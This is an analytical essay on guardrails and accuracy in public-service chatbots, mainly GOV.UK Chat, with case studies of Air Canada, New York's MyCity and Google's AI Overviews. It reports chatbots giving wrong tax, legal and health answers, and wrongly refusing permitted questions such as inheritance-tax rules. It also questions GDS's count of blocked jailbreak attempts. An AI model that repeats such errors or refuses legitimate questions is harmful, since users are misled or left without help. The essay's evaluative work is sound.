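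It said it was worried about false blocks, which would make the chatbot less useful, and that misses were acceptable in a closed pilot. That priority is sensible when invited users know they are testing something, but less so for a public service.

False blocks can add up when a guardrail has many rules. Suppose it has eight, and each wrongly stops 1% of good answers. If the mistakes are independent, the guardrail stops 7.7% of good answers. A team therefore needs to know which rules cause the blocks. In April 2026, GOV.UK Chat's guardrail still checked all its rules in one call, but the model returned the numbers of the rules an answer had broken. This gives the team much of the information that a separate call for each rule would have provided.

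### The two pilots

GDS has since run two public pilots. The figures in the table come from GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), and the model names come from the DSIT record and GDS's *We’re running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024).

| | Web pilot | App pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Start | November 2024 | October 2025 |
| Users | 10,136 | 641 |
| Questions | 23,838 | 2,670 |
| Where people found it | Selected business pages | A test version of the GOV.UK app |
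| Models | GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Sample graded for quality | 1,084 questions and answers | Answers to 1,338 in-scope questions |
| Survey responses | 576 | 45 |

GDS reports that accuracy rose from 76% in its earliest benchmark to 90%. Assessors call an answer accurate only if it meets all the standards for published content. Many of the inaccurate answers addressed only part of the question.

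In the web pilot, some people got no answer because their questions were ambiguous. GDS then let the chatbot ask clarifying questions, and it now answers 88% of in-scope questions. GDS doesn't give the earlier rate, so the size of the improvement isn't clear. Asking for clarification may also prevent errors. GDS's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reports that in a 2023 trial, the few invented answers came mostly in response to ambiguous or inappropriate questions.

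An answer takes 10.7 seconds on average. GDS prioritises accuracy over speed, although users were more satisfied when GDS simulated faster answers. It is considering streaming answers, which would require redesigning some guardrails.

### What the pilot figures leave open

The rise in accuracy doesn't show how much the guardrails helped, because GDS also changed the model, the instructions, and how it split and ranked pages and sorted questions between 2023 and 2025. The users changed too, from people running businesses in the web pilot to a much smaller group of app users. GDS credits the improvement to both its data scientists and better models. It could separate the two effects by running the old model in the new system on the same questions.

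The 90% and the 88% are also hard to combine. GDS doesn't say which sample produced the 90%, so the two figures may come from different samples, and it isn't clear whether a partial answer counts towards the 88%. If both figures applied to the same 100 in-scope questions, the chatbot would answer 88 of them, about 79 accurately and 9 inaccurately.

GDS has published no false-block rate with these results. The chatbot may have been right to refuse all of the 12 unanswered questions in every 100, because the guidance didn't contain an answer, or it may have turned away users with reasonable questions that it would have answered well.

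GDS also counted 508 jailbreak attempts across the two pilots and reports that its guardrails stopped every one. If these were a random sample of all attempts, the 3/*n* rule would put the upper limit on the success rate at about 0.6%. But GDS doesn't explain how it identified the attempts. If it counted only those that the guardrails flagged, the success rate would have to be zero, because the count would exclude any jailbreak that the guardrails missed.

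The figure also doesn't show how many honest users the jailbreak check turned away. If the check wrongly flagged 1% of the other 26,000 questions, it blocked 260 by mistake, about a third of all the questions it blocked.

The survey results are weaker evidence than they seem. In a follow-up survey of app users, 73% found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied. GDS doesn't say how many people responded, but these percentages match 33 and 29 out of 45, so they probably come from the 45 responses in the table. If so, the 95% confidence interval for the 73% is 59% to 84%. In the 2023 trial, nearly 70% of 157 respondents found the chatbot useful and just under 65% were satisfied. Users' opinions seem to have changed very little while accuracy improved a lot, perhaps because most people can't tell whether an answer about tax is complete.

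### Results since the launch

GDS opened the chatbot to all users of the GOV.UK app on 26 March 2026 and announced it on 14 May. By then more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions. GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports the same level of performance as in the recent pilot, but gives no sample size. The app had 563,000 registered users that month (Trendall, 2026, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*), so only about 1.4% of them had tried the chatbot.

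Outside tests have been small but useful. In May, the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG) asked the chatbot some common tax questions. According to LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), the chatbot gave a good answer about whether £5,000 of bank interest meant filing a tax return. But it also said that somebody who gave a house to their sister would owe no capital gains tax. Tax law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so there may be tax to pay.

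A check against the source might have caught this error, depending on what the search had found. Gifts between spouses are usually free of capital gains tax. If the software had retrieved only that rule, the answer could have looked well supported and still been wrong for a gift to a sister.

Another question was whether someone with a pension of £33,000 had to give back their winter fuel payment. The chatbot said no. The limit is £35,000 of total income, so the answer depends on whether the person has any other income, and the chatbot should have asked. It then suggested checking total income, but a reader might stop at the "no".

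LITRG found lower accuracy on tax than GDS's 90%, although it tested far fewer questions. Tax is one of the most popular subjects, so if the chatbot is less accurate on tax than on other topics, an average across all topics overstates the accuracy a typical user gets.

The tax expert Dan Neidle told The Times that some of the GOV.UK chatbot's answers about tax were misleading. *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (Horton, 2026) reports that the examples included capital gains tax and eligibility for tax-free childcare. DSIT disputes this and says the answers were appropriate, according to National Technology News' *UK government launches Claude-powered AI chatbot*. The two sides may disagree partly about what counts as a good answer. An article from Public Sector Network points out that an answer can state a general rule correctly but omit an exception or threshold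 that changes what it means for the person asking.

In the same article, a minister, Ian Murray, called the chatbot "much more accurate than the human context". There is little published evidence for this, because GDS's list of its research methods includes no test of helpline staff on the same questions. A general chatbot is a fairer comparison in some ways, since many people might otherwise ask one. GDS says that GOV.UK Chat scores higher than widely used chatbots on questions about government. The ODI, a British institute that studies data and AI, found that general models were mostly accurate on such questions but sometimes badly wrong, and that their accuracy dropped when researchers made them answer more briefly.

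The consumer group Which? may have found a false block. When a writer asked how to reduce inheritance tax, the chatbot replied "I cannot give advice" or "I can't answer that". On the third attempt, it replied that its response didn't meet its content guidelines, because the response might be unclear or misleading or might offer professional advice. It suggested rephrasing the question, but that didn't work either. The first refusals probably came from the sorting step and the third from the output guardrail.

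GDS may well want the chatbot to refuse such questions, since it isn't supposed to give advice. But it is hard for users to guess which questions it will refuse. The government's press release, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, says the chatbot is designed to handle "What free childcare am I entitled to?", a question whose answer also depends on personal circumstances. For inheritance tax, the chatbot could have explained the published rules on gifts and linked to them without recommending anything.

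### Air Canada's bereavement fares

The design of a public chatbot can fail a user in scope, detection or fallback. A scope failure occurs when the product accepts a kind of question that its makers have no good reason to trust it with. A detection failure occurs when the question is in scope but no check detects the wrong answer. A fallback failure occurs when the product declines or warns the user, but what it offers instead doesn't help.

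Air Canada's case was mainly a failure of detection. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt used the airline's chatbot while booking a flight after a grandmother's death. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's ruling in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot suggested applying for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards, which the airline didn't allow. The chatbot's reply, quoted by the law firm Lerners, said customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page with the correct policy.

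An airline's chatbot is meant to answer questions about fares, so excluding them would have made little sense. But the chatbot's reply linked to a page, written by the airline, that gave the correct answer. A check that compared the reply with that page would very likely have found the contradiction.

Such a check would work even if no AI was involved. The law firm McMillan notes in *A Word of Caution* that the decision doesn't make clear whether the chatbot used AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of that month, so somebody at the airline may have written the wrong text into a script. In that case, a confidence threshold would have been useless, because a script has no confidence score.

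The link was also a weak fallback, since Moffatt didn't open it. GOV.UK Chat relies on similar links, and GDS's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) reports that users often trusted its answers too much. Some thought the answers couldn't be wrong because they came from GOV.UK, while others thought they would notice any mistakes. After GDS redesigned its warnings, just under 80% of participants understood that answers could be inaccurate, so about one in five presumably still had little reason to check them.

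The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages (Thompson, 2024). If each right answer saves the airline a $5 phone call and each wrong one costs it $650, the airline breaks even at one error in 131 answers. Most customers who get a wrong answer will never bring a claim, which lowers the airline's average cost per error but not the customers' losses.

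Users of GOV.UK Chat are in a worse position than Moffatt. Which? explains that people who act on a wrong answer still owe the tax and may have to pay a penalty. HMRC is bound by its wrong advice only in narrow circumstances, and the repeated warnings to check the answer make it harder for users to argue that they reasonably relied on it.

### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in October 2023. The city said it would offer "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages", according to the local news site The City (2024). In March 2024 the news organisation The Markup reported that the chatbot was advising businesses to break the law.

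For example, New York's business chatbot wrongly answered that shops could refuse cash, although the city had banned this in 2020, according to TechRadar's *A New York business chatbot is sending out some particularly bad information*. Engadget reports that the chatbot also gave wrong answers about whether employers can take their workers' tips and whether landlords have to accept tenants with rental assistance.

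The chatbot got these questions wrong even though they were in its declared scope. If the city had tested the chatbot on each subject before the launch, it might have kept employment and housing law out of scope until the answers improved. For the most common questions, the city could have used fixed answers approved by lawyers, since a rule like the ban on cashless shops rarely changes.

An output guardrail could have caught some of the errors too. If the city's pages covered the ban, a source check might have found it. If they didn't, the chatbot had no basis for saying that shops could refuse cash, and a rule requiring a supporting passage for every legal claim would have stopped the answer.

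The city kept the chatbot online. Mayor Eric Adams conceded that its answers were "wrong in some areas", according to Brooklyn Eagle's *NYC’s AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024). The page told users to double-check the answers and not to treat them as legal advice. This warning shifted responsibility to users without improving the answers. A business owner who asks whether the law allows something wants a legal answer, and one who has to check every reply against the city's website could just as well go to the website first.

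In January 2026, almost two years after the chatbot's wrong answers became public, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said he would shut it down. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that he called the chatbot "unusable" and said ending it would help close a budget gap.

### Google's summaries of health information

Google's AI Overviews are AI-written summaries that appear above ordinary search results. In January 2026 The Guardian reported that some of them gave misleading health information. One advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, which experts said was the opposite of what doctors recommend. Another gave normal ranges for liver blood tests without allowing for factors such as age and sex, so someone with a serious illness might have concluded that their results were fine.

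Google then removed the summaries for two searches that asked for the normal range of liver blood tests or liver function tests. The Guardian found that slightly different searches, such as "lft reference range", still produced a summary.

These errors had different causes, and no single check would have been ideal for both. Comparing the cancer advice with reliable medical guidance might have caught that error. The liver ranges are more like the dosage question about a dog of unknown weight, because numbers can match their source and still be wrong for the reader. The summary needed either the missing details or a statement that the range depends on them.

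Google's response changed which searches get a summary, but only for particular wordings. People can ask the same question in hundreds of ways, so a rule that matches exact searches will miss most of them. GDS rejects this kind of fix for GOV.UK Chat, arguing that improvements have to work across all the subjects the chatbot covers. Google could instead use a classifier to recognise any request to interpret a test result, and withhold the summary. That would also remove some accurate summaries, but users would lose fairly little because they would still get the ordinary search results. With such a good fallback, the threshold for showing a medical summary should be high.

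### Why false blocks rarely make the news

Journalists could report these wrong answers because somebody could show what the chatbot wrote and explain why it was wrong. A false block leaves much less evidence. The user reads "I can't answer that", assumes the question was unsuitable, and phones a helpline or gives up.

Most of the inaccurate answers and refusals from GOV.UK Chat's first weeks probably never became public. If the pilot's rates held for the first 15,000 questions, and all of them were in scope, the chatbot gave about 13,200 answers, of which about 1,300 were not fully accurate, and left about 1,800 questions unanswered. The outside tests and Neidle's complaints cover a handful of bad answers and one set of refusals. The wrong answers in the news are therefore a tiny sample, and an unrepresentative one because testers tend to choose questions they expect to be difficult.

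Press reports can show that a kind of failure happens, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens or which product is safest. A chatbot that refused nearly every request would produce very few embarrassing stories, so a manager who judges a guardrail by press coverage has a reason to keep tightening it, even when the extra refusals do more harm than the errors they prevent.

Refusals occasionally become news when the subject is political. The US government launched a chatbot on America.gov on 29 September 2026, and it contradicted some of President Trump's false claims, including about the 2020 election. It then stopped answering certain political questions, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). The change led to speculation that the administration had interfered. People noticed the refusals because the chatbot had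 answered such questions earlier. Without those answers, it would have been much harder to tell that it could have replied correctly.

GDS is well placed to measure its own false blocks. It keeps questions, answers and details of the model's responses for 12 months, and these records should include many of the answers that the output guardrail withheld. If subject experts graded a random 300 of those answers, GDS could estimate the share that were false blocks to within about six percentage points. GDS could also run the model on a sample of the questions that the sorting step refused, without showing users the answers.
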